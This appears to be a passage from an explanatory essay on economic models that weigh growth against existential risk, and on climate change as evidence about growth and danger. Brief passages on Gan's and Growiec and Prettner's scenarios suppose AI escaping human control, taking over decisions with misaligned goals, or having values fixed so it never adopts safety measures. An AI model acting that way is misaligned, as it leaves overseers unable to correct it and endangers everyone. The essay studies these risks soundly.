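The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed raises the hazard rate. If society does not change its safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years.

If ζ is 1, these effects cancel. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe carry a total risk of about 9.6%, whether scientists do them in one year or ten. Charles Jones's models of dangerous technology work this way. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles cumulative risk. This might happen if scientists had too little time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts cumulative risk by about 29%.

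If the only risk is transition risk, the risk from developing new technology, then complete stagnation is always safest. Slowing down does not avoid this risk, because a slower society still performs every dangerous experiment eventually.

A planner who responds well can make faster progress safer. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. Before the planner starts sacrificing consumption, the limit is 1. In the 2024 simulation, that start is still about 25 years away, so the limit is still 1.

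The higher limit also relies on safety measures that can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses protects people from every laboratory in a city, however many there are, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation gives too much weight to measures like wastewater monitoring, and that other plausible models would probably not favour faster growth in the same way.

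### The safest speed

Real technologies bring both state risk and transition risk, and the December 2025 revision puts more emphasis on the balance between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments (quoted in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). In that case, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

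The safest rate of technological development could be above zero but still lower than today's. Suppose two societies each face a cumulative risk of 0.125 over the next stretch of development at their present speed. In the first, state risk is 0.1 and transition risk is 0.025, and in the second these figures are reversed. If ζ is 2, halving the speed doubles state risk and halves transition risk, so total risk rises to 0.2125 in the first society and falls to 0.1 in the second.

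| Speed of development | Cumulative risk where state risk dominates | Cumulative risk where transition risk dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Present speed | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Twice the present speed | 0.10 | 0.21 |

To be as safe as possible, one society should double its speed and the other should halve it, but neither should stop. 2PM concludes from the revision that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That is good advice only for a society that faces mostly state risk. *AI acceleration*, an essay on the 2024 text in the newsletter Faster, Please!, similarly argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. But if the steps themselves are dangerous, finishing sooner does not reduce that danger and may well increase it.

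Participants in the 2019 forum thread made different rough guesses about what would happen to the hazard rate if growth stopped for 1,000 years. One expected it to drop close to zero, since nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Another, who defended the draft, suggested that today's rate might be about 1% a century and would fall only to about 0.8%, because most of it came from existing dangers such as nuclear weapons and an unstable climate.

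Those guesses show how much the time horizon matters. The first participant used an estimate from Ord's *The Precipice* of about a 19% chance that human activity will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, mostly through technologies that do not exist yet. At 0.8% a century, a world without growth would take about 2,600 years to accumulate as much risk. A permanent halt to growth would therefore be safer for a very long time, though it would eventually make a catastrophe certain. A temporary halt would add 0.8% a century to the risks of later development, and would not reduce those risks unless people used the time to make that development safer.

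### Uneven progress

The favourable result for faster growth applies when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on their own fixed schedule, so that the danger per unit of technology falls as (1 + t)^−2, where t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is finite and survival is possible. Speeding technology up to (1 + t)^1.5 without speeding up the safety measures makes cumulative risk infinite and survival impossible.

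Real policy rarely speeds up everything at once. A government that funds AI laboratories may do nothing for vaccine research, and an AI company can expand capabilities research much faster than safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

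In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models uneven progress in AI, using a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, a company working at full speed would need 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If the company instead puts all its computing power into safety research for a time, then resumes development alongside further safety research, the risk is 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough to keep the danger under a fixed monthly limit without causing too much delay.

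A pause in Gan's model stops the risk from training stronger systems but not the risk from those already in use. The benefit comes from what researchers learn during the pause. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard rate, so the 8% and 75% are illustrations, not estimates of the danger. The scenario still shows how slowing one technology can reduce risk while safety knowledge keeps growing. This is compatible with the view that slowing all progress would be a mistake.

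Trammell and Aschenbrenner also reject using their work to argue against regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They say their paper does not support the view that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, which they suggest some readers might find in Andreessen's 2023 manifesto.

### Rivals and underspending

In the model, one planner makes the best possible choice for everyone, but real governments compete with one another. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quoted a criticism by Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, that raises this problem. Shulman argued that countries could have both high consumption and very low existential risk if they solved their conflicts and understood the risks. Otherwise, fear of conquest or of falling behind can drive them to spend on war and dangerous technology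 "no matter how high consumption levels are".

Each country bears the burden of its own caution, while most of the benefit goes to others. If ten equal countries each ignored the benefit to the other nine, each would act as if humanity's future were worth a tenth of its true value. In a rough calculation using the 2024 simulation's values, the hazard rate then peaks about 75 years later, at around 0.8% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of long-run survival falls from 65% to roughly 10%. The hazard rate still declines after its peak, because every country eventually becomes rich enough to value safety even when it considers only its own benefit.

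Shulman's point is more serious than this calculation suggests, because rivalry can change how countries use extra wealth. A government that feels threatened may spend new income on weapons or a race for military AI. In that case, x need not fall and growth may increase the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth with advanced AI, accepts the basic logic of the Kuznets curve but warns that a lack of coordination could stop humanity from following it. It adds that an AI system whose values became fixed before anyone recognised the danger might never adopt the necessary safety measures.

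Governments may also be spending far too little for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2024 paper by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that existing policy on existential risk is far from optimal even with a conventional discount rate, which gives little weight to distant generations. Their criticism therefore applies to the model's impatient planner as well as to one devoted to the far future.

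Underspending on safety does not by itself show that slower growth would be safer. Even if governments always spend only a tenth of what they should, they spend more as they become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing growth reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of greater wealth. This follows from their model, but nobody has shown that actual policy failures are mild or temporary.

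Underspending on safety strengthens the case for funding it directly. In the 2019 thread, a reader asked whether more investment in safety might now do much more good than faster growth. Aschenbrenner agreed that it could. But he noted that a one-time increase in safety spending might have only a temporary effect, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth would leave people richer, and more willing to pay for safety, from then on.

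### The dispute over a time of perils

The Kuznets curve gives an economic reason to believe the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis, and his *High risk, low reward* explains why the value of reducing extinction risk depends so heavily on it. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% then adds just a tenth of a century to the expected future, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century.

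The same cut is far more valuable in a time of perils. If the risk is 20% a century for three centuries and 0.1% a century after that, the expected future is about 513 centuries, and reducing this century's risk to 18% adds about 13 more. The view that risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important therefore depends on the danger ending fairly soon. Thorstad considers the evidence that it will weak.

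He also criticised the model in an earlier draft of the paper, where risk depended on how many consumption goods society produced. Under that assumption, a society can become safer by producing fewer goods and more safety. Readers of the 2019 draft questioned whether the danger comes from the quantity of goods. One suggested that the damage might already be done once people know how to build a certain kind of AI, whether they build one copy or a hundred.

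In the 2024 text, technology itself is a source of danger, since the hazard rate rises with A unless people sacrifice more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It is a clear improvement, but because β is set above α, their equation still implies that more advanced technology lowers the hazard rate whenever total consumption stays the same. Bostrom's homemade atomic bomb would be an exception, because even a country that gave up most of its income could not ensure that nobody built one.

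Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if money cannot buy safety in this way, the speed of growth makes no difference to whether humanity ultimately survives. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner similarly warned that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns.

There is better evidence that richer people want more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that an extra year of life in the United States was worth about five times annual consumption per person in 2019. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds that economic models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. But this evidence doesn't show whether societies can buy the safety they want. Estimating α and β for existential risk would require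 knowing how past changes in technology and safety spending affected the hazard rate, and the record of survival is far too short to show that.

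## What do models that weigh growth against extinction take from the record?

Economists can't use the record of survival to estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, but they can still ask how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth. To answer, they need to know how fast incomes would rise with and without the new technology, how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption, and how fast extra consumption loses value (the curvature of utility, γ). They have good historical figures for ordinary growth, and they estimate the value of life from real choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. But they have to rely on judgement for how much growth the new technology would bring and how likely it is to kill everyone.

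### A choice between growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how long to run it. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that any survivors then consume the new amount forever.

One more year of use brings a gain of 10% of consumption. Its cost is the 1% risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should therefore stop when

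value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times average yearly consumption. Policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. This ratio rises from six towards ten as people get richer, and γ determines how quickly.

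If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, the value of a year rises by one each time consumption is multiplied by 2.72, so it goes from six to ten when consumption reaches 55 times today's level. If γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches ten when c is only 1.57.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
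| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop using the system when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the planner should never switch the system on, whatever the value of γ in the table. With log utility and a 1% risk, the planner should use it for 40 years. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up".

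Halving the growth rate to 5% would have the same effect. The 10% does not come from the record either; Jones chose it as a generous assumption about AI. If AI raised consumption by only 2% for each year of use, roughly America's average growth rate over the past 150 years, the planner should refuse any annual risk above a third of 1%.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides for an October 2025 talk, Jones (2025) points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all automated work during those 150 years, yet growth did not speed up. He suggests that each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same. He calls this view pessimistic but possible, and also thinks AI could raise growth substantially over the next 25 years.

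The value of life is the best-measured input in the model, but it is an average. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, and would accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years' consumption, and would accept at most about 0.8%. Both would face the same extinction risk, so no single choice could suit them both.

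### When AI also saves lives

AI that could speed up growth so much might also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones considers this possibility in a second model, where the planner takes or refuses a single gamble. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting.

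| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because well-being has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives can justify more risk, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. People in the model also don't care whether AI or cancer kills them, so a large enough cut in ordinary deaths can make up for a considerable risk of extinction.

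The record only partly supports this scenario. Much of the past gain in life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, and nobody has yet extended adult lives to close to 200 years. Jones also assumes that the death rate without AI would stay at 1% forever, though death rates fell throughout the last century without advanced AI. If ordinary medicine would bring some of the same improvement, only the rest is a benefit of AI, and the acceptable risk is lower.

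Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change mortality, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner gives great weight to the additional people. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, a planner who counted every generation equally would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's lifespan.

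The planner in these models treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lead to more caution. He also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

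Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers making AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending up to 5% of GDP a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

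This comparison leaves out how much good the spending would do. The October slides include it in a formula, where s is the share of income that society should spend:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a low estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180 years' consumption for the rest of a person's life. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

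Jones's slide has question marks next to the effectiveness and the risk but not the value of life. If the risk were 0.1%, the answer would fall to about 0.18%, and an error of similar size in the effectiveness would have the same effect. In most of the cases he tried in the full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. He thinks spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. He raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for it, because AI companies do not bear most of the risk they create.

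This conclusion holds across a wider range of risk estimates than the one about whether to develop AI. People who put the risk at 1% and at 5% might disagree about whether to build the system, but both would want to spend far more than $100 million, Ord's estimate of what the world spent on reducing existential risk in 2020. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would not be convinced that more spending is justified.

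### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers four branching points in the future of AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. Such AI may or may not arrive. If it does, it may or may not take over the main decisions. If it takes over, its goals may or may not fit human welfare. Even if they fit at first, they may go wrong later, when nobody can correct them. If both outcomes are equally likely at every point, the overall chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 19%.

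Growiec and Prettner say there is no historical precedent, or even a close analogy, from which to estimate these chances. They choose probabilities for the branches that roughly reproduce the published guesses of researchers and executives, which run from under 0.01% to over 95%. They take their growth rate without an AI takeover, 1.75% a year, from historical data. For growth after a takeover, they use 20% to 30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. The record for computing power is long, but whether the whole economy could grow as fast depends on their theory that machines would replace human labour completely.

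In the main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. A planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain at some later date, the AI would be worth having only if that date were at least 196 years away. If instead the hazard rate kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept the AI.

The 0.28% limit is far stricter than anything in Jones's tables, mainly because Growiec and Prettner use a very high value of life. They set well-being to zero at subsistence consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. At that level, if γ is above 1, another dollar is worth almost nothing compared with staying alive. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but values a year of life at six years' consumption, as Jones does.

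| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk if the value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

People's choices between pay and danger don't suggest that anyone values a year of life at 430 years' consumption, let alone 47,000. If a year of life is given a value close to what economists have measured, a planner with γ at 1.5 should still refuse a 20% risk of extinction but would accept a 10% risk. The conclusion that society should avoid such AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life that conflicts with the evidence.

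Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to remove the risk. At 30% growth and with log utility, which gives a reasonable value of life in their model, people would give up as much as 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid an immediate 10% chance of extinction. Growth would return their consumption to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. At 5% growth, they would still give up as much as 71%. These figures are for a guarantee of safety, which no safety programme can offer. Jones's 1.8% is a better guide to a budget because it accounts for the possibility that spending achieves little.

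### Science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2024) makes the fullest use of the historical record in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He asks whether speeding up science would be good if it also helped people engineer deadly pathogens. He draws on a 2016 paper in which Jones argued that, as people get richer, it may be best for them to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. Jones also showed that health had taken a rising share of both research and total spending.

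To measure the benefits of science, Clancy imagines the world stopping all of it for one year. He attributes half of America's 2% annual income growth to scientific and technological progress. He then assumes, based partly on patent records and partly on guesswork, that a year without science would leave incomes 0.25% lower from then on. Life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he attributes 56% of that to science, a share that starts from the assumption that half of the gain comes purely from science. Estimating the benefits therefore takes judgement about what caused the gains, even though the data are good.

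Clancy weighs the benefits against the danger in a simplified version of the model. He values a year of healthy life at about two years' income, so 0.25% more income improves a person's life by 0.125%. Lifespans that are 0.26% longer add another 0.26%, for a total of about 0.39%. He supposes that a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. Doing the year of science brings the danger forward by a year and puts both lives at risk, but only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. The parent should favour the science if the extra chance of death in that year is below half of 0.39%, or about 0.2%.

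The full model puts the limit at about 0.15% a year. To reach it, engineered pandemics would have to kill a larger share of the world's people every year than COVID-19 did in 2021. Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament. The forecasts of people with strong records on short-term questions imply an extra annual risk of death of 0.0021%, and those of specialists in biological threats imply 0.0385%. Both are well below the limit, so the benefits of science exceed its harms in the model. In the baseline model, a dollar spent on science does 326 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year if the short-term forecasters are right, and 239 times as much if the specialists are. After further adjustments, his preferred estimate is about 70 times.

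Clancy also estimates a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. The arrival of AI that transforms society accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and other causes of extinction and a major economic break account for the rest. Science takes about 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide. At 2% a year, there is only about a 22% chance that past trends will still apply by then, and the high returns to science already allow for this.

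The income and mortality data do not account for extinction, and including it can reverse the conclusion that speeding up science is beneficial. The specialists forecast an annual extinction risk of 0.0228%. At that risk, Clancy finds in one version of the model that speeding up science is a mistake if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. The other forecasters put the risk about 140 times lower, so by simple proportion the future would have to be worth roughly 14,000 years for speeding up science to be a mistake. The income and mortality data cannot show which group is right or how much the future is worth.

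### Would faster progress bring the end forward?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that advancing progress might be good or bad overall. He imagines all progress, including science, institutions and moral norms, happening a year earlier. If life keeps getting better, people seem to gain in every later year, but humanity will not last forever, and the value of the change depends on whether its end also comes earlier.

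In a simple example, humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

If progress is advanced by a year and an asteroid causes extinction on a fixed date, people skip a poor year and gain an excellent one at the end. If extinction instead comes from an invention that people will reach after a certain amount of progress, they skip a year and get nothing in return. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

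Ord says the historical evidence for progress could be "entirely moot" if progress has also been shortening humanity's future, though he does not claim that it has.

Ord considers several replies. Progress might lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but he thinks the natural risk of extinction is too small for this to matter much, and the fossil record supports him. Another reply is that people could speed up only the safer kinds of progress. He is open to that, but points out that it supports only some kinds of progress and may justify delaying others. An economist could also give future well-being less weight, so that getting the benefits sooner makes up for a shorter future. Ord finds this troubling because people now would gain at the expense of people at the end of humanity's future. He accepts that progress may still be better than stagnation, since his argument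 is only about making progress happen sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on state risk, the danger of staying at a given level of technology, suggests a stronger reply. If the present hazard rate is 0.1% a year, jumping ahead by a year means humanity loses one year at today's quality of life but avoids a 0.1% chance of losing everything that follows. The jump is worthwhile if the expected future is worth more than 1,000 years at today's quality. The future easily exceeds that value in their 2024 simulation, where humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. But this reply works only if the jump avoids the danger. If the risk comes from developing new technologies, jumping ahead doesn't avoid it, and Ord's lost year is a real loss.

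## What does climate change show about growth and danger?

Scientists have tracked climate change for decades and traced most of it to the fossil fuels behind modern growth. It therefore provides firmer evidence about growth and danger than models that weigh growth against extinction, which rely on guesses about dangers that nobody has measured.

Coal freed industrial countries from using land to grow their fuel. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that England in 1850 would have needed a forest larger than the country to replace its coal with firewood. Coal, oil and gas later powered the factories, transport and fertiliser plants behind much of the rise in living standards. Burning them also releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

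### A cost missing from the income figures

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. A driver who burns a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage worldwide, so the litre does about 44 cents of damage. The driver pays for the petrol but not for the damage, most of which falls on people in other countries or later generations. GDP includes the sale of the petrol but doesn't subtract the damage.

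The omission can be large even for a single industry. Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and William Nordhaus calculated in 2011 that air pollution from American coal-fired power plants caused damage, mostly through early deaths, that exceeded the value the plants added to the economy.

Damage from CO2 is harder to notice because the gas builds up slowly. By 1950, people had released about 230 billion tonnes of it from fossil fuels, slightly more than the world now emits in five years. Five years of current emissions raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to the latest UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). At that ratio, all the fossil fuel burned before 1950 had warmed the world by about a tenth of a degree. A tonne of CO2 causes most of its warming within about ten years, but the warming lasts for centuries,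 and ice sheets take even longer to finish melting.

An economist who judged fossil fuels in 1950 by income and life expectancy would have seen large benefits and no sign of a global hazard. The warning came from physics. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C, well above today's best estimate of 3°C. He expected the warmth to be pleasant, but he had found the effect decades before anyone could have seen it in economic data.

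### Which pollutants fall as countries get richer

Optimists can reply that growth also pays for the cleanup. The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for cleaner surroundings. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found this pattern in 1995 for most of the air and water pollutants they studied. Most of these pollutants began to fall before income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars. The standard example is sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages the lungs. American emissions have fallen by more than 90% since 1970.

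CO2 does not follow the curve reliably. In 1995, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden estimated that CO2 emissions would peak at an income of about $35,000 a person using one version of their equation, and at more than $8 million using another. Even the result for sulphur depends on which countries are in the sample. David Stern and Michael Common found in 2001 that sulphur emissions peaked at an income of about $9,000 when they used data only from rich countries, but at over $100,000 when they used data from the whole world.

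Cuts in sulphur and carbon emissions differ largely in who benefits. After smog killed thousands of Londoners in 1952, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956, and the people who paid for cleaner fuel also breathed the cleaner air. With CO2 cuts, as with efforts to reduce existential risk, most of the benefit goes to other countries. If a country suffers 1% of global climate damage, avoiding a tonne of CO2 that would do $190 of harm worldwide is worth only $1.90 to that country. Greater wealth may raise both figures, but it does not close the gap between them.

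Governments did close a gap of this kind for the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists expect it to recover over most of the world by about 2040. This was easier than phasing out fossil fuels, which still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon became available.

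Some countries have nevertheless cut their emissions while growing richer. Britain's emissions fell by about half between 1990 and 2022, while its economy grew by nearly 80%. Part of the fall came from importing goods that British factories once made, but emissions fell even with those imports counted. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel, the critic of "new optimism", found in 2023 that 11 rich countries had cut their emissions on this stricter measure. But at their recent pace, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

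Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the summary on Desdemona Despair. The United States, one of the world's richest countries, had by far the largest increase in 2025, NDTV reports. Its emissions rose partly because power companies burned more coal. Wealth gives a country the means to cut emissions, but the record does not show that cuts follow automatically.

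### Cheaper clean energy and the warming outlook

The falling cost of clean energy is better evidence that growth can help repair the damage. According to Our World in Data, electricity from new large solar plants became 89% cheaper between 2009 and 2019, and onshore wind power became 70% cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total installed capacity has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price to roughly a tenth.

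Cheap solar power also weakens the problem of shared benefits. A country that would pay only $1.90 to avoid a tonne of CO2 will still build solar plants if they cost less than coal. But Germany and other countries subsidized much of the early demand that brought prices down, partly because climate scientists had warned them. Although growth supplied the money and engineering, people had to take the danger seriously before they spent that money on solar power.

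UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* tracks progress in limiting climate change, and the table gives its projections of warming by 2100. The 2024 and 2025 projections appear in PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 projections appear in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
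| Current policies continue | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Countries fully meet their pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

Changes in method account for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. The outlook for pledges worsened in 2026, partly because the United States had formally left the Paris Agreement and partly because researchers had revised past emissions upwards. If countries also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

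The Paris Agreement's aim of keeping warming to 1.5°C can no longer be met without a substantial overshoot. In UNEP's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require cutting emissions by an average of 5.7% a year until 2035 and removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, though UNEP is unsure that so much can be removed.

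Global emissions have instead risen by 0.8% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the previous quarter-century. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, emissions growth of 0.8% means emissions per dollar of output fall by about 2% a year. To reach UNEP's target with the same economic growth, that figure would have to fall by about 8% a year.

People can also adapt to the warming that does occur. The Bhola cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. Cyclone Amphan, another very powerful storm, killed fewer than 50 there in 2020, after better forecasts and a network of shelters allowed the authorities to move more than two million people to safety. Such successes are strong evidence that richer, better-organised societies can protect themselves from weather, but weaker evidence that they can cope with slow changes such as the loss of an ice sheet,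 because people who moved away would have no safe coast to return to.

### *The Limits to Growth* and a bet on metals

The broader argument about growth and the environment took shape before climate change was a major political issue. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In their standard run, resources became so costly to extract that industry and then population collapsed during the twenty-first century. When they doubled the supply of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The book did not predict that the world would run out of resources by 2000, though people often remember it as having made that failed forecast.

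Nordhaus and other economists objected that such models left out prices and gave technology too small a role. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so miners look for more of it, manufacturers switch to other materials and recycling becomes profitable. The physicist Graham Turner found in 2008 that 30 years of data had followed the standard run fairly closely. But the collapse in that run comes after those 30 years, and the model's more hopeful runs also show growth during them, so the match does not test the prediction of collapse.

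The book did better on CO2, which has no such price. It projected a concentration of about 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 369.

The economist Julian Simon believed that prices and invention would counter scarcity. In 1980 he offered the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected scarcity to grow, a bet on the price of any raw materials Ehrlich chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the bundle cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

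The bet was a poor test of Ehrlich's wilder forecasts, although they were wrong. Bill Anderson-Samways, writing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, treats the result as a plain defeat for Ehrlich, who once said he would "take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". But Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski applied the bet's terms to ten-year periods from 1900 onwards and found in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. Metal prices swing widely over a decade, and they were high when the bet began.

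In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 trends. They predicted, for example, that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994 and that the air would contain more CO2. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, such as life expectancy, rather than on conditions that might affect it. He would have lost on temperature and CO2 but probably would have won on life expectancy over the same years, so the winner would have depended on which measure they chose.

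### Putting a price on the damage

Economists try to measure how climate change affects welfare by estimating how much it will reduce income. Nordhaus began developing the best-known tool for this, the DICE model (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), in the early 1990s, and won a Nobel Prize for the work. In DICE, the economy produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. A planner compares the cost of cutting emissions now with the value of the damage avoided later, giving less weight to harm in the distant future.

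The damage function sets the share of output lost at each level of warming. In the 2023 version, it is

D = 0.347% × T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius. At 2.8°C, the world would lose about 2.7% of its output. If income grew by 2% a year, that loss would set it back by less than a year and a half of growth. Partly because the damage is so small, the best policy in the 2016 version of DICE allowed about 3.5°C of warming by 2100.

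Nobody has observed a modern economy in a world 4 or 6°C warmer, so the formula extrapolates well beyond the evidence. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much the extrapolation matters in a 2012 paper by proposing another damage function, which gives similar losses at moderate warming but far larger ones at higher temperatures.

| Warming | Output lost, DICE 2016 | Output lost, DICE 2023 | Output lost, Weitzman |
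|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8°C | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
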